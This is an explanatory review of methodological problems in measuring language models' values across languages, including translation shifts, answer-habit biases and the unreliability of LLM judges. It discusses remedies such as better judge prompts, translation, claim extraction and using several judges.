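Among 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Meyer and colleagues found that larger models had slightly less bias, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any personality trait. If models fell back on habits mainly because they misunderstood the questions, better models should have much less bias.

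The ten commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open models. Their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. For two of the five traits, the typical commercial model was no more biased than the typical individual. Greater ability may therefore reduce bias, but developers also train commercial models differently, and ten models are too few to separate the two influences.

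Poor comprehension could create this bias if a model overlooks the word "not", because it would then answer a statement and its negation alike. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08, so overlooked negations can't explain their results. But they used the English wording, and a model may still miss a negation in a language it reads less well.

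## Comparing answers across languages

Even if a model reads a translated question correctly, it may be answering a slightly different question from the original. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, noticed that the official German version is about sex "with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the official Arabic version is about sex outside marriage. Both are narrower than the English, though the paper doesn't call them bad translations.

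A test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every language. A simple model of a single question shows how this can fail:

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise.

Here the value is how permissive the respondent is about sex, with 0 for someone average. The intercept is the answer an average respondent gives, and the loading is how far the answer moves when the value rises by one. These are invented figures for the three versions, leaving out the noise:

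| Version | Answer | Permissive model (value 2) | Strict model (value −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 + 1 × value | 8 | 4 |
| German | 5 + 1 × value | 7 | 3 |
| Arabic | 6 + 0.5 × value | 7 | 5 |

The German wording describes something that more people disapprove of, so its intercept is lower. Both models look one point stricter in German, although neither model's position has changed. The distance between them is still 4, so they can be compared with each other within German. In Arabic, the mention of marriage makes the answer depend partly on something other than the attitude being measured, so the loading falls. This makes the permissive model look stricter and the strict model look more permissive.

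Poor comprehension has much the same effect as a low loading. If a model understands the question only a share *c* of the time and otherwise guesses, with an average guess of *g*, then

average answer = *c* × (intercept + loading × value) + (1 − *c*) × *g*.

With the English figures, *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 5.5, this comes to 5.75 + 0.5 × value. The two models would average 6.75 and 4.75, almost the same as in the Arabic row. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the translation or the model's Arabic is at fault.

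### Why shifts are hard to detect

A question has shifted if its translation gets a different answer from someone with the same values. Shifts easily affect a short questionnaire. If each of Hofstede's questions had a 30% chance of shifting, independently of the others, all four questions on a scale would be free of shifts only 24% of the time, or 6% if the chance were 50%. It is difficult to find out which questions have shifted.

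Translation errors are easier to find in a maths test than in a values survey, because maths questions have right answers. When strong models fail an easy question in Swahili, an evaluator can check whether the translation changed a number. A different answer to a value question may reflect a different value, so it doesn't show that the translation is wrong. The evaluator can still compare it with answers to other questions on the same scale, but Hofstede's scales have only four questions each, and people's answers to those questions barely correlate. The comparison also won't reveal a problem that shifts every answer in the same direction, perhaps because the Hindi for "very important" is stronger than the English.

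Survey researchers disagree about how much invariance to demand. According to Didenko and colleagues, Christian Welzel and several others consider strict invariance excessive, while their critics have shown that ignoring it can distort conclusions. Welzel's index of emancipative values, on which Didenko and colleagues based part of their benchmark, fails the strict test with human respondents. Only its "pro-choice" part was equivalent across countries. Evaluators of language models who insisted on strict invariance would therefore have few questionnaires to use. A more practical test is to change the wording and see whether the conclusion changes.

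### One test in several wordings

Levy Yeyati applied this test to the political differences between English, Spanish and French. The researchers gave five models the official versions of the Political Compass Test, four times in each language. They repeated the test with new Spanish and French translations from DeepL, a machine translation service. They also reworded the statements in all three languages by having DeepL translate them into German and back. In the main test, only nine of 3,720 planned answers were missing or unusable, so failed replies can't have caused the differences.

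These are the shifts on the economic axis when the language changed from English to Spanish. Positive numbers are shifts to the right. An asterisk means that the 95% interval excluded zero when the researchers resampled the statements 10,000 times, so the direction of the shift did not depend on a handful of statements.

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Reworded Spanish and English |
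|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13* | 2.66* | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91* |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47* |
| Mistral Large | −1.72* | −1.19 | −1.56* |

Across both axes and all three pairs of languages, 13 shifts were robust with the official translations by a slightly looser standard (a 90% interval). With the new translations, 12 of them kept their direction and stayed robust, so the official translations are not the main cause of the shifts.

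Rewording the statements changed the results more. GPT-3.5's move to the right disappeared, and Qwen, which hadn't moved before, now moved 1.5 points to the left. Some of this change came from the English scores, because four of the models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further to the right on the reworded English statements than on the original ones. The English score, which researchers usually treat as a fixed baseline, therefore also depends on how the statements are worded.

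A few statements also had a large influence. Five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total movement between English and Spanish, and five of the 43 social statements accounted for 38%. Before looking at the answers, the researchers checked every Spanish statement for changes in meaning and flagged ten. Excluding those ten did not reverse any of the robust shifts, so the causes must include something subtler than plain mistranslation.

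Switching to the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test changed which models moved. GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral Large now moved left on economics in Spanish, and GPT-3.5's move to the right was again absent. Only Mistral Large moved left on both tests. Results differed between languages throughout, but the direction of the difference for a given model was often inconsistent.

Poor comprehension could plausibly explain the results of one of the five models, GPT-3.5. In French, its score moved from −5.7 to −0.9 on the economic axis and from −3.9 to 0.3 on the social axis. The new scores are close to the centre, where a model that misunderstood many statements would probably end up. GPT-3.5's answers to the two French translations also agreed less (a correlation of 0.83) than those of the other models (0.93 to 0.97).

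GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large moved away from the centre on both axes in French. GPT-4o, for example, went from −5.3 to −7.7 on the social axis. Misunderstanding should have moved them towards the centre. The shift still doesn't prove that they express different values in French, because the labels on the answer scale are also translations. If the French for "strongly agree" sounds milder than the English, a model may choose it more often and get a more extreme score with the same opinions.

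### What screening removes

Weeber and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They tested models on 239 statements from voting advice tools in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. According to Levy Yeyati's summary, the differences between languages were negligible overall and significant on only a few policy issues. For instance, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers trained models on political preferences in English alone, the answers shifted almost equally in all five languages, which suggests that the models drew on much the same opinions in each.

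However, Weeber and colleagues started with 15 models and kept only the six that met their criteria for robustness. Suppose a model interprets 95% of the statements correctly in English but only 70% in Italian. Its Italian answers will change with the wording, so it is likely to fail the screening, which also removes the difference between its English and Italian answers from the sample. The remaining models handle all five languages well. If text quality were the only cause of language differences, these models should show none.

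The result therefore fits the quality explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that language doesn't matter. Testing the nine excluded models would help to decide between these two explanations. If the models' answers differed between languages by more than their general inconsistency could produce, and differed most in the languages the models handled worst, the screening probably removed a quality effect.

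Screening doesn't always remove the differences. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) used European Values Study questions in English and in human translations into Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They tried every order of the five answer options, both letters and numbers as labels, and three prompt endings, which made 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages. Of more than thirty open models, they kept the seven whose most common answer made up over 40% of the total, twice what random answering would give.

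This screening was stricter on language differences than it looks because the total included all eight languages. A model that gave consistent answers within each language but different answers across languages would have done badly. Even so, all seven remaining models answered some questions differently depending on the language.

To separate such differences from noise, Labat and colleagues calculated how much easier it becomes to predict an answer once you know the language:

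mutual information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty once the language is known.

Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, measured in bits. If a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, the uncertainty about its answer is 1 bit before you know the language and 0 after, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it agrees half the time in every language, knowing the language doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0. The total counts of agreeing and disagreeing answers would be the same in both cases.

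When the answers were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, language accounted on average for between 0.19 bits (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.35 bits (Qwen 2.5 7B) of the uncertainty in a model's answers, or about a sixth to a third of the total. The order of the options had a similar effect in bits, but there were 120 orders and only eight languages. After an adjustment for this difference, language was more informative than order for every model. The type of label had little effect.

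Most of the differences were in questions about work and family. When asked whether adult children have a duty to care for ill parents, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in all eight languages. Qwen 2.5 72B mostly agreed in five, was neutral in two and disagreed in one, and the 7B version agreed in only two. But in every language, all seven models rejected favouring men over women in hiring.

That agreement is some evidence against poor comprehension, since a model that couldn't read Czech would not reliably reject a sexist statement in Czech. It isn't conclusive, because Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have produced the consensus on discrimination and the environment. Such a model might recognise a sexist statement from a few words, while a question about duties to one's parents requires it to understand the whole sentence.

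The design also can't rule out that translation changed the meaning of the questions. Labat and colleagues used one translation of each question per language and didn't test paraphrases. If the Norwegian word for "duty" is milder than the English one, all 720 Norwegian prompts contain the milder word. The model's answers would then be consistent within Norwegian and different from English, which is the same pattern we would see if the model expressed different values in Norwegian.

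### What "yes" means

Answering "yes" to a negative question can mean different things in different languages. Someone who asks in Japanese whether an act wasn't wrong may get the answer *hai* ("yes"), meaning that it wasn't, whereas "yes" in English might mean that it was. A program that counts every "yes" as condemnation will misread some of these replies.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* measures how often this happens. It tests eight models, including Claude Opus 5, on short stories about right and wrong in six languages. A fixed rule classified each reply by its opening word, and another model judged the whole sentence. For plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the two readings disagreed on 3.3% of the replies. For negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", they disagreed on 31.3%. The full sentences still expressed nearly the same judgments as replies the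 models had written freely, so the models had changed their use of "yes" rather than their judgments.

Plain questions have a smaller problem, which asking each one both ways can reveal. Let *a* be the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and *b* the share when the question is "Was it right?". Then

judgment = (*a* + *b*) / 2

habit = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

If a model asked in English answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 80% of the time, its judgment is 0.7 and its habit is −0.1, a preference for "no". If its judgment is the same in Korean but its habit is −0.2, an evaluator who only asks "Was it wrong?" will record 0.6 in English and 0.5 in Korean, and may report that the model is more lenient in Korean.

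This example is realistic. All 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no", by 0.11 on average, and the size of this bias depended mostly on the particular combination. Correcting every model by the same amount in a given language would therefore leave much of the error uncorrected.

When the models chose between two explicit statements instead of answering yes or no, their judgments were fairly similar across languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's judgments in two languages differed by 0.10 per story, compared with 0.15 for two different models in the same language. Each language's average judgment of each story was then subtracted. In 39 of the 48 cases, a model's remaining pattern most resembled its own pattern in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. With freely written sentences, the number fell to 15.

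So on these moral questions, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. But the six languages (English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French) all have plenty of text online, so the result is limited evidence about languages with less, such as Swahili or Igbo. Subtracting each language's average also removes anything that affects all models alike, including the effect of a badly translated story. The figure of 39 therefore shows that models keep their individual differences across languages, but it doesn't show that the translations were equivalent.

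### Prompt language and named culture

If a model had learned a society's values along with its language, its answers in that language should be closer to those of the people who speak it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested this with ten models, 11 countries and 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. They asked the models to answer in the local language as a human, in the local language as a person from the country, or in English as a person from the country.

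Changing only the language affected the answers about as much as naming a culture did. On Hofstede's questions, the spread between countries, as a share of the average answer, was 0.21 when only the language varied and 0.15 when the questions stayed in English and only the named culture varied. On the World Values Survey questions, the spread was 0.16 for language and 0.18 for named culture.

The direction of the movement was another matter. These are the correlations between the models' scores and the countries' actual scores on four of Hofstede's dimensions, averaged over the ten models:

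| Dimension | Local language only | Local language and named culture | English and named culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The last two columns are the most informative about text quality because the named culture is the same in both. Translating the prompt into the local language made the answers match the country less well on all four dimensions. Weaker comprehension or shifts in the meaning of the translated questions could explain this, since either would change the answers for reasons unrelated to the culture. A correlation over 11 countries is unreliable on its own, and the ten models aren't independent checks because they were all given the same translations.

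A better match in English may come from stereotypes rather than better knowledge of the culture. When Gemini was asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was organising bike tours past windmills and cheese factories. Stereotyped answers like this can put countries in roughly the right order without resembling what Dutch people would say or how the model answers them when they write in Dutch.

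The models' consistency gives a different impression from the correlations. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn repeated the same prompt, the answers were about equally consistent in every language, though slightly more so in Dutch and English. If the models had often been guessing in the weaker languages, their answers in those languages should have varied more. But a model can misread a question the same way every time, which repeating the prompt wouldn't reveal.

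Failed replies were a problem for some models. In the version that asked for a general human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of the English prompts but only 36% of the Persian ones. Its English and Persian averages may therefore be based on quite different sets of replies. Qwen answered every prompt in every language, so failed replies can't explain the differences between its answers across languages.

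### Why stable rankings don't settle the matter

Because absolute scores depend so much on wording, an evaluator might trust only the order of the models, and Didenko and colleagues make a case for this. They gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and in Russian translation, and ranked them by how often they chose the more secular or emancipated option. The two rankings agreed more than chance would predict. In an earlier study using Hofstede's dimensions, the same group found that answers often varied more across languages within one model than across models within one language.

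There are reasons for caution about the stable ranking. Two of the 11 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave the same answers as each other to every usable scenario in English, so the comparison may cover only ten distinct models. The shifts of more than 20% of the scale reported alongside the stable rankings are between roles and between topics, so they don't show how far translation moves the scores.

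The size of the gaps between models' scores partly explains the contrast with Levy Yeyati's reversed rankings. On the English economic axis, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were within 0.07 points of each other, so a tiny shift could change their order. Rankings are more likely to stay the same in another language when the models' scores are far apart.

Even a perfectly stable ranking could be a ranking of comprehension. Suppose that three models would all choose the emancipated option in 80% of the scenarios they understand, and that they pick at random in the rest. If *c* is the share they understand, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × *c*:

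| Model | Understands in English | English score | Understands in Russian | Russian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.785 | 85% | 0.755 |
| B | 80% | 0.740 | 65% | 0.695 |
| C | 65% | 0.695 | 45% | 0.635 |

The three models rank in the same order in both languages, and each looks less emancipated in Russian, even though all three have the same values wherever they understand the question. This can easily happen in practice, because a model that is better than others in English is usually better in Russian too.

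An evaluator can check for this by comparing the value ranking with a ranking of how well the models understand the scenarios. To measure understanding, the evaluator can add a factual question to each scenario, such as who wants the marriage and who objects to it. If the value ranking stays the same when the evaluator counts only scenarios that all the models understood in both languages, comprehension is a much less likely explanation. The filtered comparison only works if enough scenarios remain, and those will tend to be the simpler ones.

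### Changing one thing at a time

When someone writes to a chatbot in Hindi instead of English, the model has to read and write Hindi, and it may also infer that the user lives in India. A weak command of Hindi can affect both its reading and its writing, but the inference about the user can change its advice even if it reads and writes Hindi perfectly.

Won and Hu's main comparison changes all three. In one condition, the model received a question in, say, Korean and answered in Korean. In the other, it received the English question and answered in English as a "native Korean speaker". They also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing from the situation and finding a less direct approach, which they call redirection. These are the results across 12 languages and eight models:

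| Condition | Confrontation | Withdrawal | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question in English | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Native language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| English, as a native speaker | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

Using the native language lowered the rate of confrontation by 5.3 points, compared with only 1.8 for the persona, so the persona is a poor substitute for the language. But the table can't show whether the other 3.5 points come from reading the question in another language, answering in it, or how the models represent a native speaker.

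Won and Hu tested one possible cause, the machine translation of the questions. They repeated the analysis using only questions that were almost unchanged when translated back into English, which left from 139 of 600 questions for Japanese to 463 for Spanish. In all 12 languages, the differences in confrontation and redirection between the persona and the native language kept the same direction. Bad translations therefore don't explain the direction of the result, although a question can be unchanged when translated back and still sound blunter or more polite in the other language than in the original.

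Varying the three things separately would take eight conditions for each language. Here are the most useful five for the woman whose parents have arranged her marriage, with invented scores from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist):

| Question | Answer | Country named | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | None | 4.5 |
| Hindi | English | None | 4.3 |
| English | Hindi | None | 3.3 |
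| Hindi | Hindi | None | 3.0 |
| English | English | India | 4.1 |

In this example, reading Hindi lowers the score by 0.2, writing Hindi lowers it by 1.2, and mentioning India in English lowers it by 0.4. The evaluator should look first at the Hindi answers and at how the value judge scores them, particularly if the judge is a language model that favours English. If the drop had come with the Hindi question, the most likely causes would be comprehension and the wording of the translation. The remaining three conditions name India with Hindi questions, Hindi answers or both, and show whether the effects are additive or depend on each other.

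The separation isn't perfect. A Hindi question also hints at where the user lives, though naming the same country in every condition removes most of this problem. Writing in Hindi may also lead the model to draw on different training texts, which could change its values without any loss of quality. Questionnaire answers are often just numbers, so the evaluator has to ask for a sentence to vary the answer language.

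Each question also needs at least two independent translations into each language, preferably by people, since two machine translation systems may make the same mistakes. It needs two English wordings as well, because rewording changed the models' English scores so much in Levy Yeyati's test. Suppose the two English versions score 4.5 and 4.3, and the two Hindi versions 3.0 and 4.1. The averages differ by 0.85, but the two Hindi versions differ by 1.1. On that one question, there is no good reason to attribute the gap to the language rather than the wording. If 50 questions show the same gap, and the first translation scores higher on some while the second scores higher on others, the wording of individual questions is unlikely to be the cause.

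## Scoring values in open-ended text

When someone asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage, it writes several paragraphs of advice, which may not match the options it would pick in a questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. Free text also avoids models' preference for certain answer options or positions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, for instance, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) let models answer a values questionnaire in their own words and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 10.

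Scoring open-ended text moves much of the quality problem from the answering model to the value judge. The answering model no longer has to follow a format, but the judge has to work out what each reply recommends, and it may do so less accurately when the reply is clumsy or in Hindi.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reports the near-zero correlation (0.04) between models' questionnaire values and their free-text values. The questionnaire and the free text were about different situations, which may explain part of the mismatch. When models rated ready-made responses to the same dilemmas that they answered freely, the median correlation between the two sets of values was 0.43. Ratings and forced choices correlated at 0.73, but both used the same ready-made responses, so any scoring mistake affected both in the same way, whereas scoring free answers adds new mistakes.

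Chetvergov and colleagues also ran five scoring methods on the same free-text answers. One found no value in 47% of them, while another found several values in 96%. Each of these two methods picked the same main value as a third method for fewer than one in three answers. A free-text value profile therefore depends heavily on the scoring method as well as on the model.

### Do judges favour English or fluency?

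Earlier research found that language models used as judges give higher ratings to answers in widely used languages and to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for low perplexity explains the preference for widely used languages. It used 11,478 exam questions in English and professional translations into 14 other languages. Seven judge models, including GPT-5.1 and two models trained specifically for judging, chose between the correct answer and a wrong one.

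When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of training text can't be the only reason, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. The gap between English and other languages was larger in subjects like psychology and business than in maths and engineering. It may therefore also be large when judges score advice about families, which has more in common with psychology than with maths.

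The researchers then paired an English answer with one in another language and calculated

preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language.

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 65% when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 0.20. A judge that considered only the content would score 0. When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When the question was in a language other than English, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred English answers, M-Prometheus almost always preferred answers in the question's language, and some judges' preferences varied by language.

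To find out whether perplexity was responsible, Zhou and colleagues had to measure it without penalizing answers for their style. A model that would normally answer in a full sentence gives a bare phrase high perplexity, whatever the phrase means. So they had each judge answer the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the correct and wrong answers in that style and marked the words that carried the answer. They calculated perplexity over only those words' tokens. In "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi", only the probability of "Nairobi" counts.

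When M-Prometheus judged English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

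Zhou and colleagues then compared two regressions:

preference = *a* + *b* × perplexity difference + error

preference = *a* + *b* × perplexity difference + a constant for each language + error.

The regressions are nested, meaning the longer one contains everything in the shorter one. Adding the language constants improved the fit, most of all for low-resource languages like Yoruba and much less for Chinese. If perplexity explained all of the language bias, the constants would be zero and adding them wouldn't improve the fit. The researchers conclude that language bias is more than an effect of fluency.

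That conclusion is a little too strong. Perplexity isn't comparable between languages, so the constants may partly correct for differences in how the tokenizer treats each language. Nobody checked the restyled answers by hand, and the paper acknowledges that noise in the perplexity measurements would make language look more important than it is. The answers were professional translations, so presumably few were badly written. High perplexity in Yoruba mostly reflects how poorly the judge handles the language, rather than clumsy writing.

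These judges were picking correct exam answers, so the results apply to value scoring only by analogy. A judge that prefers English answers won't necessarily score them as more individualist. But the study shows that a judge can treat the same content differently in different languages, even when told to ignore the language of the answer.

### Consistency across languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge parallel answers on five tasks covering 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa:

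kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported average is about 0.3, but the detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These figures understate how consistent the judges were. Every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, which makes chance agreement very high. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study (0.54, on summaries), but its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time.

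The grades are closer to what a value judge produces, but this kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. A more useful measure for value scores is how far the average score moves when the same text appears in another language. Fu and Liu found that consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, which is still a reason to check those languages first. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

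KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, avoids the need for human labels by damaging good answers on purpose. The program cuts off the end, shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names or pads the text with repeated sentences. The judge then has to choose between the original and the damaged version, in both orders, and the original is always the right choice. These are the results for a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

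| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders | Preferred the padded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict about half the time. The other differences are less certain, since there were only ten original answers per language. The padding figures come from 40 judgments each, so the gap between English and Hindi is 3 judgments against 10. The damage may also differ across languages, because one of the methods removes capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic don't have capital letters.

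An evaluator can adapt this method to a value judge by damaging a reply without changing its recommendation. The value score should then stay the same. Shuffling sentences or adding padding is suitable, but cutting off the end is not, because the recommendation often comes last.

### What happens when models score values

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and language models for the morals of 14 stories in 14 languages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. This is the share of morals in which they found none:

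| Annotator | Human morals | Machine-written morals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Two annotators can agree on most labels and still produce very different results. Gemini and GPT-4o agreed on 85% of the individual labels, but Gemini labeled nearly every text as expressing a value, while GPT-4o labeled over a third of the human-written morals as expressing none. The gap between people and machines was 33 points with one annotator and 5 with the other.

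Both annotators found values more often in the machine-written morals than in the human-written ones. Wu and Piper suggest that models may state common values more explicitly than people do. For a Korean story, one person wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote "Selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival." GPT-4o's moral is much easier to match to a value, but it has a different message, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from clearer wording. The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI-written ones too closely, which may have widened the gap.

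A judge may detect a value in a text but name the wrong one. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values. The models named the intended value first for 68% of the texts and had it among their top three for 89%. Many of the errors were much more common in one direction than in the other. Models read universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (care for people close to you) in 29.5% of cases, but the reverse in only 2.9%. They read tradition as conformity in 13.7% of cases and conformity as tradition in 2.3%.

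On balance, these errors led the models to overstate self-direction, stimulation and hedonism by 4.9 percentage points and understate security, conformity and tradition by 3.0. Such a judge would overestimate the emphasis on personal freedom in a set of replies and underestimate the emphasis on tradition. Accuracy also varied by judge. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model, Gemma 4 26B, labelled 86% of all the texts correctly. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the texts, so it's unclear whether clumsy writing makes the confusions worse.

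Naming the user's country in a judge's prompt, as Jeripity Venkata's audit of chatbot advice did, may also bias the scores. A judge that associates India with collectivism might score ambiguous advice to an Indian user as collectivist, or as strikingly individualist compared with what it treats as normal there. When the user's question named India, the replies averaged 2.93 in Hindi and 3.05 in English, while the German equivalents averaged 4.15 and 4.40. The models may really have advised Indian users differently, but bias in the judges could account for some of the gap.

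The country name's effect on the judges matters less when comparing languages within a country, because the judges saw the same name both times. To measure its effect on other comparisons, an evaluator could have the judges score the same replies again with another country's name, or with none. If a reply scores 3.8 as advice to an American and 3.3 as advice to an Indian, changing the name alone shifts the score by half a point.

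### How clarity moves a value score

If a judge gives a 3 to every reply whose position it can't recognise, the average moves towards the middle, just as it does when failed questionnaire answers count as 3. Other judges count how often a value appears, as in the study of story morals. A reply that they can't interpret adds nothing to the count. If such a judge recognises the value in a share *d* of the replies that express it, then

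measured share = *d* × true share.

Here are some invented figures for a judge that recognises 95% of the positions in clear replies and 60% in unclear ones:

| What the replies express | Clear replies | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist advice (position 4.5) | 4.43 | 3.90 |
| Collectivist advice (position 1.5) | 1.58 | 2.10 |
| Tradition, in half of the replies | 47.5% | 30% |

Unclear writing makes every value look rarer in a count. If a model gives the same advice in clear English and unclear Hindi, the Hindi advice could look less individualist on the scale and less traditional in the count.

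There is little direct evidence of how often judges default to the midpoint. One of Jeripity Venkata's judges, Llama 3.3 70B, scored nearly every reply close to neutral for autonomy, authority and family, with standard deviations below 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 scored the same replies with standard deviations of 0.60 to 1.19. The replies came from strong models, so the judge is a more likely cause of the near-neutral scores than the writing. But the prompt may have encouraged such scores, because it defined 3 as "balanced", offered no option for an unclear reply, and left out the user's question. Without the question, a judge may not be able to tell what a reply such as "talk to them honestly before you decide" is about.

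### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the judge to score only content | Attention to style and grammar | The judge may not manage it |
| Translating everything into one language | Uneven command of languages in the judge | Translation can change tone or repair bad writing |
| Rewriting everything in one style | Differences in fluency | The rewriter can change the advice |
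| Extracting claims before scoring | The influence of style and padding | Emphasis and omissions get lost |
| Using several judges | The quirks of a single judge | Shared biases remain |
| Calibrating with native speakers | Errors in a particular language | Time and money for every language |

**Better instructions** cost almost nothing, though the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested show that an instruction to ignore something may not work. It is more promising to give the judge an alternative to guessing. For example:

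> Read the question and the reply. Copy the words that tell the person what to do. Then rate the recommendation from 1 (put the family's wishes first) to 5 (put the person's own wishes first). Use 3 only if the reply clearly gives both equal weight. If you can't tell what it recommends, write "unclear" instead of a number. Ignore grammar, style, length and the language of the reply.

The evaluator can then report the unclear replies separately and work out bounds for them, as with failed answers to a questionnaire. Copying the recommendation makes the score easier to check, and asking for reasons may help too. In Fu and Liu's test, asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed rules for each grade did not help, and kappa was only 0.22 when explanations and rules were combined.

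**Translation** lets the judge score answers in the language it handles best, usually English. However, Jain and Chopra found that translated answers kept some of their original advantage or disadvantage in quality. A good translator may also turn garbled Hindi into clear English. This helps estimate the values the model would express if it wrote better Hindi, but it misrepresents what Hindi speakers read.

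If the evaluator translates only the Hindi replies, they are comparing translated text with original text. To see how much translation affects the scores, they can translate some English replies into Hindi and back. If the English average falls from 4.5 to 4.2, translation could also account for about 0.3 points of a gap between the languages. Wu and Piper found that people who read translated stories agreed with each other about the moral as much as people who read the originals. That is mildly reassuring about translation, but it doesn't show how a model scores translated advice.

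**Claim extraction** splits a reply into short statements, such as "the decision is yours" and "tell your parents kindly", and scores those. The main scoring method in *STONIC* works this way and also records whether a statement supports or opposes a value, since "don't let tradition decide for you" mentions tradition but rejects it. In earlier work that Chetvergov and colleagues cite, trained annotators accepted more than 85% of the extracted statements.

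The main method found no value in 47% of the answers. Extraction probably didn't cause this, because another program found values in 96% of them after the same extraction step. But extraction did affect which value scored highest. With that program, the top value after extraction matched the one from direct sentence-by-sentence scoring in only 59% of answers, compared with 82% for direct scoring of the whole text.

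Extracting claims from a reply also hides what the reply omitted. In the example of the eldest son who wants to work abroad, extraction would yield several claims about visas and none about his parents. A judge who sees only those claims can't know that the reply ignored half of his question.

**Using several judges** is sensible, but it doesn't correct a bias they share. Jeripity Venkata's two judges correlated at 0.575, so by the Spearman-Brown formula their average score has a reliability of about 0.73. The formula treats a shared bias towards individualism as reliable measurement. When Fu and Liu had three open models vote, the result was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it beat the best in only two of ten comparisons.

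### Checking whether rewriting has changed the values

Rewriting every reply in the same fluent style is the riskiest solution, though it seems the most direct. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the restyling introduced a contradiction, which they don't point out. The question was what it means for an action to be intrinsically permissible. GPT-4.1 copied the phrase "regardless of its consequences" from the judge's own answer into both versions, so the wrong answer described the action as permissible both "only because of its effects" and "regardless of its consequences".

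Vague advice is even harder to rewrite. If the original reads "family and happiness both matter, and every situation is different", a clearer version either stays noncommittal or takes a side that the original didn't. If it takes a side, the evaluator measures the rewriter's values. The evaluator should therefore instruct the rewriter to leave undecided replies undecided.

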